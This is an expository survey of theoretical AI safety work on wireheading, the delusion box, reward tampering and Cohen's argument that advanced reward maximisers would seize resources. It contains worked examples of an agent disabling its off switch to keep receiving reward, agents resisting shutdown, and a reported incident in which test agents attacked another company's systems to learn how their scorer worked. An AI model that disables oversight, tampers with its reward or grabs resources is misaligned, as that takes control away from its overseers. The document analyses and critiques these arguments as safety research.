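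**The goal-seeking agent** also uses the box, because its utility function depends only on its percepts. Suppose three percepts are enough to show that the goal has been reached, but actually reaching it takes ten actions. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so by Ring and Orseau's inequality the agent prefers the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho$ errors before it has learned something whose prior weight is $\rho$, because each wrong prediction discards at least half the remaining weight. If all worlds with a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and the actual world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes about 20 errors before it learns that there is a box and about 1,000 before it identifies the actual world. It can therefore program the box to print a predictable sequence, and so stop making errors,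 long before it understands its surroundings.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when its observations rule out possible environments. Suppose eight environments remain possible, all with a box. If the agent programs the box to print zeros, it sees zeros in all eight and rules out none. If it looks at the inner environment instead, three yes-or-no observations could narrow the eight to one. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

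Ring and Orseau call their seven results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they do not call proofs. The thresholds for the first two agents follow from the assumed bounds by simple algebra. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that the arguments about the reward, goal and prediction seekers, although written formally, are not complete proofs. He adds that the reasoning does not depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so it is not specific to AIXI.

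### Code that the environment can change

An agent that cannot die risks nothing by spending all its time on the box. Ring and Orseau therefore move the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. The agent's action now has a third part, its proposed next version, and the environment returns a percept and the code that will actually run next.

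The agent is mortal in this setting because a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its utility. (Martin and colleagues instead treat the missing probability of a semimeasure as the chance of death.) Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The survival agent benefits from exploring because knowledge of its surroundings helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it stops exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers such an environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the real environment had become harmless.

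Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker with the survival agent in a special case where only two programs can run: the original reward seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box print zeros. The original sets the box to print the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically.

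This equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau say only that it is reasonable to assume similar behaviour from an agent that is still learning. They also assume that the box can change the reward without changing the agent's other observations, so a wireheading reward seeker can still see threats coming. They note that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its capacity to reason.

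The other agents face harder choices. A goal seeker generally has to replace its real observations with invented ones, so it can't see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box if that is not too dangerous. For the prediction seeker, observing the world helps it survive but also causes the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

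### The simpleton gambit

In the special case, the reward seeker loses all its reward if it loses its code. The outcome changes if the simpleton receives a high reward. Orseau and Ring's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), lets the environment read the agent's code but not write it. The environment can then offer the agent an extremely high reward on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action, as described in the *Simpleton Gambit* entry on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

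If an agent believes the offer, its utility function implies how it should respond:

- The reinforcement-learning agent accepts, because a simpleton that receives 1 at every step collects more reward than a clever agent that receives 0.6.
- The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment promises to produce the goal sooner than the agent could.
- The knowledge-seeking agent accepts if the simpleton would receive more informative percepts than the agent could find through its own experiments.
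- The prediction-seeking agent's answer depends on where its predictor is. If the predictor is part of the code it gives up, it can make no more correct predictions. If its utility function does the predicting, an environment that becomes perfectly regular would satisfy it.
- The survival agent refuses, because any change to its code reduces its utility to zero.

The reward seeker and the survival agent respond differently to the gambit. The reward seeker protects its code only when its reward depends on that code, and gives the code up if the reward would continue or increase without it. A designer could not rely on the agent to do this, because it must believe that the rewards will continue. According to LessWrong, an agent that accepts a false offer ends up with very low reward and unable to act.

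Hibbard proves that a self-modifying agent will keep its present policy, and with it its utility function, if it changes itself only for a strict gain and discounts the future at a constant rate. This does not rule out accepting the gambit, because his proof also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, whereas the gambit rewards the agent for a change that the environment must be able to read. The outcome also depends on how the agent values a future in which it has changed, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

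### A box that someone can switch off

A numerical example shows how a delusion box can give an agent a new reason to stay running. Suppose a cleaning robot has 1,000 steps left and does not discount later rewards. It receives a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning and would receive 1 per step for using the box. The owners leave the robot on while it cleans. When it uses the box, the floor gets dirty, and after each step there is a 1% chance that they switch it off permanently. The robot could first spend 50 steps disabling the switch, during which it would receive no reward and have no risk of being switched off.

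| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Clean for 1,000 steps | 600 |
| Use the box at once | About 100 |
| Disable the switch, then clean | 570 |
| Disable the switch, then use the box | 950 |

If the switch cannot be disabled, the robot cleans, because the box would last only about 100 steps on average. The threat of being switched off keeps it cleaning as long as the risk per step is more than about 0.11%. Without a box, the robot has no reason to disable the switch, since it would lose 30 units and protect nothing. With both a box and a way to disable the switch, its best plan starts with disabling the switch. Even if a failed attempt left it with no reward at all, it would still try whenever its chance of success was above about 63%.

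If the owners instead remove only the box and let the robot return to cleaning, using the box at once is worth about 640 units. The robot therefore wireheads even without protecting itself, although it still does better by protecting the box first.

A robot can also have a reason to stay running without wireheading. If the owners had the same 1% chance per step of switching off a working robot, cleaning would be worth only about 60 units, and disabling the switch would raise that to 570. If the owners would leave a working robot alone, the box gives it a motive to disable the switch that it would otherwise lack. The box also keeps the reward per step at its maximum, so the robot can gain only by making the reward last longer. An argument published in 2022 extends this reasoning from protecting the reward to seizing resources.

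### A demonstration in a gridworld

In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built simplified versions of AIXI that run in a web browser. One demonstration places an agent in a gridworld, a maze of square tiles. In the standard maze, each step gives a reward of −1, and a dispenser somewhere in it gives rewards of 100. For this demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$.

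The agent first searches for the dispenser as usual. When the special tile comes within the agent's six-step planning horizon, it stops searching and goes straight to the tile. After the modification, every action gives the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

The demonstration illustrates the reasoning but is weak evidence for it. A reward of $10^{16}$ is so much larger than any other in the maze that almost any competent maximiser would choose it, and Aslanides says that wireheading is rational for a reward maximiser almost by definition. The agent was also an approximation that searched a limited number of plans. Nobody in the maze could switch it off, so the fact that it sat idle afterwards does not conflict with the prediction that a mortal reward seeker would protect itself.

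### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard replies to Ring and Orseau by changing what the utility function measures. His agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief rather than by what he can see. A pleasing visual delusion would make it harder for him to look after them.

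One of his two examples can be checked by hand. A world contains a variable that is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent earns 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the variable's next value. It can overwrite its own view of the variable but cannot change the variable itself. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, an average of

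$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875 .$$

If the agent overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and its utility averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. If its utility had instead compared the guess with what it observed, the agent could have made its observations match its guess and averaged 1.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to infer a variable that it never observes directly, in a world that, at each step, has a 1% chance of departing from its regular cycle. He proves that this agent also will not overwrite its observations once it has learned the right model. The general reason is that these agents do better when their estimates of the world are more accurate, which requires real observations.

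Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the claim for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, the agent loses its incentive to keep observing once it has an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without looking.

The approach also depends on knowledge the designer must supply. Nobody can write a utility function over the variables of a model that the agent has not yet learned, so Hibbard proposes descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of its model. His example is a utility of 1 when a person called John Smith is healthy. The agent may fail if the description matches nothing in the learned model. The description may also match the wrong thing. If the agent's model identified John Smith's health with his hospital record, the agent could raise its utility by editing the record and would have no reason to consider this a delusion.

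In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) agrees that the method requires an accurate model but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, which would harm any agent, but it is less convincing for the hospital record, because an agent can correctly predict everything it observes and still attach its utility to the wrong part of its model.

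Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose another remedy, in which the agent treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it must learn. A constraint on the agent's actions, stated in terms of its own beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead without requiring the designer to list forbidden actions. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also discusses problems that would remain if wireheading were prevented, including badly specified reward functions and changes in the situations the agent encounters.

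An agent that avoids the delusion box may still try to expand its own capabilities. Hibbard's agents have reason to preserve their ability to observe, and he says the same motive may lead them to increase it. He adds that an agent may modify its physical implementation to gain computing resources.

### Whether a knowledge seeker would want resources

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it does not deceive itself and stays interested in its whole environment. The agent still has to survive, because it needs its code intact to keep choosing informative actions. They do not analyse whether it would also gather resources, but its utility function allows a rough answer.

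Suppose the agent starts with $2^{20}$ equally probable environments and values only what it will know after ten steps. Using its existing senses, it can halve the number of possible environments at each step. It could instead spend the first four steps building an instrument, learning nothing during that time, and then divide the number by eight at each of the remaining six steps.

| Plan | Environments left after ten steps | $\rho(h)$ |
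|---|---|---|
| Use existing senses | 1,024 | $2^{-10}$ |
| Build the instrument first | 4 | $2^{-18}$ |

The agent builds the instrument, and the same calculation favours building it for any period longer than six steps. Materials, electricity and access to laboratories can therefore be useful to an agent with no interest in reward. Its utility function also gives no weight to what an experiment uses up or destroys, unless the loss would leave the agent less to learn later.

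The risk the agent would accept to build the instrument depends on the exact form of its utility. Suppose building it might destroy the agent before it has learned anything, so that $\rho(h)$ stays at 1. With a utility of $-\rho(h)$, the agent builds only if the risk is below about 0.1%, because it can get close to the best possible score of 0 without the instrument. If its utility were the number of halvings, it would compare a certain 10 without the instrument to a possible 18 with it, and accept any risk below 44%. Ring and Orseau describe their mortal knowledge seeker as somewhat timorous, which fits the smaller figure.

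Noise can also satisfy some knowledge seekers with little effort. Aslanides tested three designs in a gridworld with a tile next to the starting point that produces random percepts. Two of them value improbable percepts, as Ring and Orseau's agent does, and they watched the noise without exploring further. The third values changes in its own beliefs, so it ignored the noise and explored normally. In a separate experiment without the noise tile, this third agent visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps over 50 runs. Because only real discoveries satisfy this agent, it also has more use for equipment than the other two.

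The agent's demand for equipment can end. When Aslanides gave the same agent a simpler model in which only the dispenser's location was unknown, it wandered at random after finding the dispenser because it had nothing more to learn. In the universal class, the mixture's probability for a deterministic world's percepts never falls below $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the world's shortest description. An agent in a world with a 1,000-bit description can therefore gain at most 1,000 bits of evidence, however much equipment it collects. The actual world may need a far longer description, and the limit would then do little to restrain the agent in practice.

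## The argument that a reward maximiser would seize resources

The cleaning robot that disabled its off switch needed 50 steps and no outside resources. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider a far more capable agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that such an agent can never separate a message from what it refers to. If people send the agent a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. It then has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent.

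Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this is because the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. That conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen, the paper's first author, explained them in order and answered objections in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

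### The box and the camera

Cohen starts with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Designers want an artificial agent to raise the number. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent has no model of the world at first, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

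Two hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far:

- **Distal:** the reward is the number that the box displays.
- **Proximal:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. The agent can separate them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The program reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis.

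No experiment could have the opposite result, because every reward has to pass through the camera. The same reasoning applies to hypotheses that place the reward closer to the agent, such as the hypothesis that it is the number in a wire or in a memory cell.

Cohen avoids the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would solve the problem. The box already measures the right thing, and the problem comes from the physical channel that carries the measurement. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the opposite case, in which human preferences are too complex to write down correctly. They observe that most reported examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. But they argue that a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes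 tends to cause a catastrophe.

### Six assumptions

| | Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | The agent thinks of the camera as well as the box |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It runs a test when the test is worth its cost |
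| 3 | The distal hypothesis does not start out far more plausible than the proximal one | A test has a realistic chance of paying off |
| 4 | Experiments cost little | The agent runs the test and drops the distal hypothesis |
| 5 | With a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to take over the world | Lasting control of the camera is within reach |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it can win | People cannot prevent the takeover |

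AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, since it considers every program that fits its history and plans optimally under the resulting mixture. Whether it meets the other four depends on its prior, how far ahead it looks and the world it acts in. All six are open to dispute for agents that people might build.

### Whether a trained agent would think about reward

Cohen illustrates the first assumption with an agent that plays a long series of video games, playing each one 50 times. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what earns points, test its guesses, and use the remaining attempts to score as highly as it can. He expects some difficult and economically valuable jobs to require the same ability.

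The interviewer raises an objection from Alex Turner's online essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training may never produce an agent that thinks about reward. A breeder who keeps choosing the best of ten puppies at some task will eventually have dogs that are good at it, but the dogs don't need to know that anyone was choosing. Similarly, training might use reward to select for useful behaviour without making the agent want reward.

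Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but replies that an agent facing new games must observe something that shows what counts as success, such as the score, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. His reply makes it likely that a general-purpose learner treats some of its observations as evidence about its goal. It does not establish that the learner would value the observation itself over the success it indicates. That claim depends on the third assumption.

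Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people aim to do this. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only through lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted human behaviour to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary cases, including ones as new as sperm banks, and correct the agent's behaviour in advance. This is a forecast about future training methods, and the argument is weaker for systems trained without such a model.

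The second assumption can also fail. Suppose an agent learns a game in which the prize is always on the right, and then keeps going right after somebody moves the prize. It has assumed that going right earned its past rewards, without testing whether reaching the prize did. Cohen thinks this rigidity would limit how capable an agent could become. He does not regard rational testing as inevitable, because he has designed an agent that violates the assumption by being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. But he claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that test rationally unless somebody deliberately builds one that does not.

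### How plausible the camera hypothesis is

The third assumption can fail for a chess program, for example. The hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is short, while the alternative hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it and a physical process that could deliver the reward without a win. Cohen thinks the alternative is so much more complex that a rational chess program would spend no time on it.

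An agent that works with computers and cameras already needs a detailed model of them, so the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera adds little to what it has to represent. In the universal class, the third assumption is a claim about description length. A proximal hypothesis ten bits longer than the distal one may still be worth testing, but one that is 1,000 bits longer would never be worth testing in practice.

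One of the interviewers suggests that designers could cover the camera themselves during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the designers would also need a channel for this message. If they press a button to cancel a reward, the evidence still fits a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Repeating the trick in different ways might eventually make the proximal hypothesis too complex to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work. He therefore leaves open the possibility that designers could make the third assumption false.

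Designers could also change how the agent evaluates its plans. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find shortcuts to their reward signal. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe one remedy, a design principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards.

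Putting paper over the camera is a different kind of interference because it changes the reward function's input, not the function itself. If the current function takes the camera's digits as input, it gives the maximum reward when the camera is covered. The remedy would also need a function that refers to the box or to the world behind it, which raises the problem Hibbard faced of matching a description to the right part of a learned model.

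### What one test is worth

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and does not discount later rewards. Covering the camera takes two steps, during which it earns nothing, so the test costs 1.2 units. Afterwards it has $N$ steps left. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent can keep the paper in place and earn 1 per step, a gain of 0.4. If the distal hypothesis is right, it removes the paper and goes back to work. With probability $p$ for the proximal hypothesis, and if nobody interferes, the test is worthwhile when

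$$0.4\,pN > 1.2, \qquad \text{that is, when } pN > 3 .$$

With 10,000 steps left and a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 40 units, or 38.8 after subtracting the reward lost by running the test. The agent would run the test at any probability above 0.03%, so the proximal hypothesis can be up to about 11.7 bits longer than the distal one. Each doubling of the remaining time raises this limit by roughly one bit.

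Cohen gives a case in which testing would be pointless because one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. The expected gain from testing is about two billionths of a unit, far less than the reward lost by testing. With only five steps ahead, the agent would need to think the proximal hypothesis at least 60% likely before testing it.

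Making an agent short-sighted is therefore one way to make the fourth assumption, that experiments sacrifice little reward, false. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as the argument predicts, and he finds it hard to imagine a takeover by an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards. But he warns that such an agent might be able to break the clock that ends the hour. Designers would have to consider how long it would take to do that, as well as to take over.

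Human supervision can also make a test lose the agent more reward. Covering the camera might lead the owners to switch the agent off for good immediately after the test. In the case with 10,000 steps and a probability of 1%, the agent would run the test only if the risk of this was below about 0.64%. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find an experiment that sacrifices little reward in most situations, but it would have to be one that nobody notices or minds. The agent could also get the same evidence by accident, without giving up any reward, if a reflection made the camera misread the display and the agent knew from another source what the box showed.

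### From the camera to the energy supply

After the test, the agent acts to keep a 1 in front of the camera at every future step. A piece of paper achieves this until somebody removes it. People would want to remove it because the agent has stopped improving the world. The agent therefore gains by making sure they can't remove the paper, cut the wire or switch off the computer. Even if people couldn't interfere, accidents and natural disasters still could. When the interviewer suggests that the agent could just seal itself in with its paper, Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came.

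He gives the example of an agent that can raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If failure would cost it the whole period, the improvement is worth

$$(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \times 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ years} = 0.9 \text{ years}$$

of maximum reward. A further tenfold reduction in the risk is worth about 33 days, and the one after that about three days. These gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. The agent has no other use for its energy, since its reward per step is already at the maximum and nothing in its goal counts energy as a cost. Cohen concludes that it would use all the energy it could obtain to protect the process that delivers its reward.

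Discounting reduces the amounts of reward involved. If an agent's discount weights make its entire future worth 100 years of present reward, the first improvement is worth about 47 minutes of present reward. The agent would still make the improvement if it lost no reward by doing so.

Risk is a more serious obstacle to unlimited expansion. When the interviewer asks why the agent would not just rewrite its own reward counter, Cohen answers in part that an agent almost certain of maximum reward should avoid doing things that have never been done before. But a planetary defence system has never been built either. If building one carried a one-in-a-million risk of breaking the agent's arrangements, the agent would lose a year of expected reward to gain 0.9 years, so it would not build it. Cohen's reasoning supports taking resources whenever this lowers the total risk, but further expansion might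 stop lowering that risk well before the agent had used all available energy.

He also argues that rewriting the reward counter would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down. The agent would need to secure the computer as well, just as the cleaning robot's best plan was to disable its switch before using the delusion box.

The agent might seek power even without a shortcut. Cohen says that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might do so to make sure that the world really did stay good. Under his assumption about the box, the result would then be good for people. The agent's long horizon and the possibility of interference therefore give it a reason to seek power, and how it resolves the ambiguity about reward determines what it uses that power for.

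### Whether anyone could stop it

The easiest way to make the fifth assumption false is to restrict what the agent can do. A program that can only move chess pieces has few ways to influence the world outside the game. Cohen accepts this and has helped to design an agent that is confined with its operator and stops receiving rewards before the operator leaves. But restrictions also make an agent less useful, and he expects the assumption to hold for agents that act freely in the world. He bases this on his judgement of what is possible, since no theorem or example shows that one agent could take over the world.

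One could object to the sixth assumption on the grounds that large and capable groups have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agrees that conquering the world is very hard. He also doubts that a weaker version of the argument would work for a weaker agent, because people would switch off an agent that cannot win as soon as it did anything that looked bad. On this view, a reward maximiser behaves well until it can prevail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do later.

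Cohen doubts that other advanced agents would keep a reward maximiser in check, because they would also take control of their rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them forever if they didn't interfere, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally capable agents would have little to fight over, because a defence against comets would protect both their rewards. Designers could instead reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen considers this unstable because the first to gain an advantage would win.

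The offer is less attractive if the overseeing agents might not get what it promises. Suppose an overseer earns 0.6 per step for honest work, and would get 1 if the stronger agent kept its promise and nothing if it didn't. The overseer should accept only if it thinks the promise is more than 60% likely to be kept. An agent that wants to protect its own reward as much as possible has a reason to remove the overseers later, and they could foresee this. Cohen's reply must therefore also assume that a much more capable agent can make its promises credible to weaker ones.

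### Empowerment as a motive of its own

In Cohen's argument, power is a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that universal agents also seek power for a more direct reason. They contrast this with reward-based accounts, such as Cohen's and Turner's theorems on power.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. Let $z$ be the agent's next $k$ actions and $f$ the future that results. The mutual information $I(z;f)$ is the amount that someone would learn about the actions by seeing the future. Empowerment after history $h$ is the largest value it can take over all ways of choosing the actions at random:

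$$\mathcal{I}(h) = \max_{p(z)} I(z; f \mid h).$$

In a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures it can choose between. If one of the 456,976 four-key sequences starts a machine and the rest do nothing, the agent can choose between two futures, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If every sequence orders a different product, its empowerment is about 18.8 bits.

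Exact empowerment is usually too hard to compute. Researchers therefore guess the actions from the future using an approximate rule $q$, which gives an estimate that is never higher than the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi call the best such estimate variational empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, and write it as

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{I} - \min_{q}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\Big].$$

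Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $q$ is replaced by $\zeta$, a weighted mixture of policies used by Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's exhaustive search through future actions by learning to predict its own behaviour. It raises the weight of policies that predicted its past actions well, then estimates how good each action would be if it then behaved as the mixture predicts.

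The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy and is zero when the two are the same. If the optimal policy always presses a certain button and $\zeta$ gives that button a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that as Self-AIXI learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. Variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and they conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to resemble, also maximises empowerment. They derive the same expression, with its sign reversed, from active inference, a theory in which agents minimise a quantity called free energy.

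### Why a tight bound is not a drive for power

The conclusion does not follow from the decomposition. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate $\mathcal{E}$ equals the true empowerment $\mathcal{I}$. If $\mathcal{I}$ is 2 bits and the divergence falls from 1 bit to zero, the estimate rises from 1 bit to 2, but the agent has as many options as before. Reducing the divergence to zero maximises the estimate over approximations $q$, not over the situations that the agent could bring about.

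An agent can even reach a divergence of zero by giving up all its options. Suppose it must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters. Each room has four buttons, and the agent presses one at every step.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Distinguishable results of one press | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment over one step | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The optimal policy enters the left room. Once Self-AIXI has learned to do the same and predicts its own choices perfectly, the divergence is zero and the estimate is exact. The agent has then maximised its reward and ended up with no empowerment.

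The definition of the future causes another problem. Hayashi and Takahashi measure the information between the actions and the resulting history, but in their notation, as in AIXI's, a history includes the actions. Anyone who knows the history therefore knows the actions, so the maximum information is the same in every environment. With four buttons, it is 2 bits per step in both rooms. Measuring the information between the actions and only the percepts that follow would restore the difference between the rooms.

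It is also unclear that Self-AIXI has the motive in question. The abstract describes the divergence as one of Self-AIXI's "established terms", but Hayashi and Takahashi add it themselves. Their rule chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. They say that setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back the original agent. They also say that the term can drop out of the choice when the optimal policy is deterministic.

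The term is supposed to move the agent towards the optimal policy, but with a positive $\lambda$ it does the opposite. If the optimal policy gives an action probability 0.9 and the mixture gives it 0.1, the logarithm is about 2.2, so the rule penalises the better action. A negative $\lambda$ would correct this, and the appendix describes $\lambda$ as positive in one place and negative in another. Even with the right sign, the term would draw the agent towards whatever earns the most reward, including the left room.

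Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and describe their results as primarily conceptual. In their informal example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same immediate reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that values empowerment for its own sake would choose the region with more actions. Designers can give an agent this preference by adding an empowerment bonus to its goal, and researchers do use such bonuses to encourage exploration. AIXI would choose that region only if it expected the extra control to bring more reward later, so power would again be a means to reward.

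### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR; Greenblatt 2026), written by outside researchers, concludes that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and adds that some agents joined to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. The incident supports the first two assumptions of Cohen's argument, since the agents formed hypotheses about what determined their scores, ran experiments to test them and sought outside access while doing so. It is weaker evidence for the rest. The agents were wrong about an important part of how the scorer worked, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, although many of those had little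 left to lose. They were trying to pass particular tests, and the report describes no attempt to secure a reward signal indefinitely. They also left extensive records of what they were doing, whereas Cohen expects a reward maximiser that cannot yet win to avoid anything that looks bad. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it cannot settle whether the agents valued reward itself or had learned a habit of looking for ways to pass.

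## The case that self-preservation depends on how the agent is specified

Cohen's reward maximiser resists shutdown because it expects to lose reward. How much it expects to lose depends on three choices that a designer might consider technical details: where zero sits on the reward scale, which utility function the agent uses to judge a future in which it has changed, and how much weight it gives to each environment before it has learned anything. Changing any of these can make an agent stop protecting itself, even if its world and its reasoning ability stay the same.

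### Death as missing probability

AIXI's definition does not mention death, but Martin and colleagues read the missing probability of a semimeasure literally, as the agent's chance of dying. In their definition, the probability that the agent dies at step $t$ in environment $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$ and action $a_t$, is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If an environment gives the two possible next percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the agent dies at that step with the remaining probability of 0.1. This counts as death because a policy needs a history ending in a percept before it can choose an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition is also very general, because every possible sequence of death probabilities has a matching semimeasure.

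A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the death state has a reward of 0. They take an environment with missing probability and assign that probability to a new death percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because each term that the change adds to the sum contains a reward of 0.

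An agent that models its world with semimeasures behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 at each step, although nobody specified that value in its goal. It can also take death into account when planning without representing it explicitly.

### Moving the zero point

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best, because every future gains the same amount. When death is modeled as missing probability, the addition can change the best policy, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other rewards change.

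Suppose an agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 and expects a reward of 0.6 per step for as long as it lives. Its life is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, life is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If the designer had modelled death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 there too, death would be worth −10 and the agent would still prefer to live.

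Martin and colleagues prove a theorem for each case, about an agent that already knows its true environment:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent does not take an action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above zero.
- If all rewards are negative and an action that is certain to kill it at once is available, the agent takes such an action.

The second theorem requires rewards strictly below zero. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, an agent that could earn 0 at every step would be indifferent between doing so and dying.

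Both theorems concern certain death, but a smaller shift also changes how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose the agent can keep its present job or take one that gives a reward of 0.7 per step but carries a 2% chance, at each step, of dying before the reward arrives.

| Subtracted from every reward | Safe job | Risky job | Immediate death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0 | Safe job |
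| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 | Risky job |
| 1 | −4.0 | −2.5 | 0 | Death |

The agent changes jobs once the designer subtracts more than about 0.11. Martin and colleagues say that, in a certain sense, the reward range determines how strong a universal agent's drive for self-preservation is.

The shift also affects Cohen's argument, which assumes that a longer life brings more reward. When rewards range from −1 to 0, death guarantees the best possible total, so an agent that knew an easy way to die would have no use for the energy.

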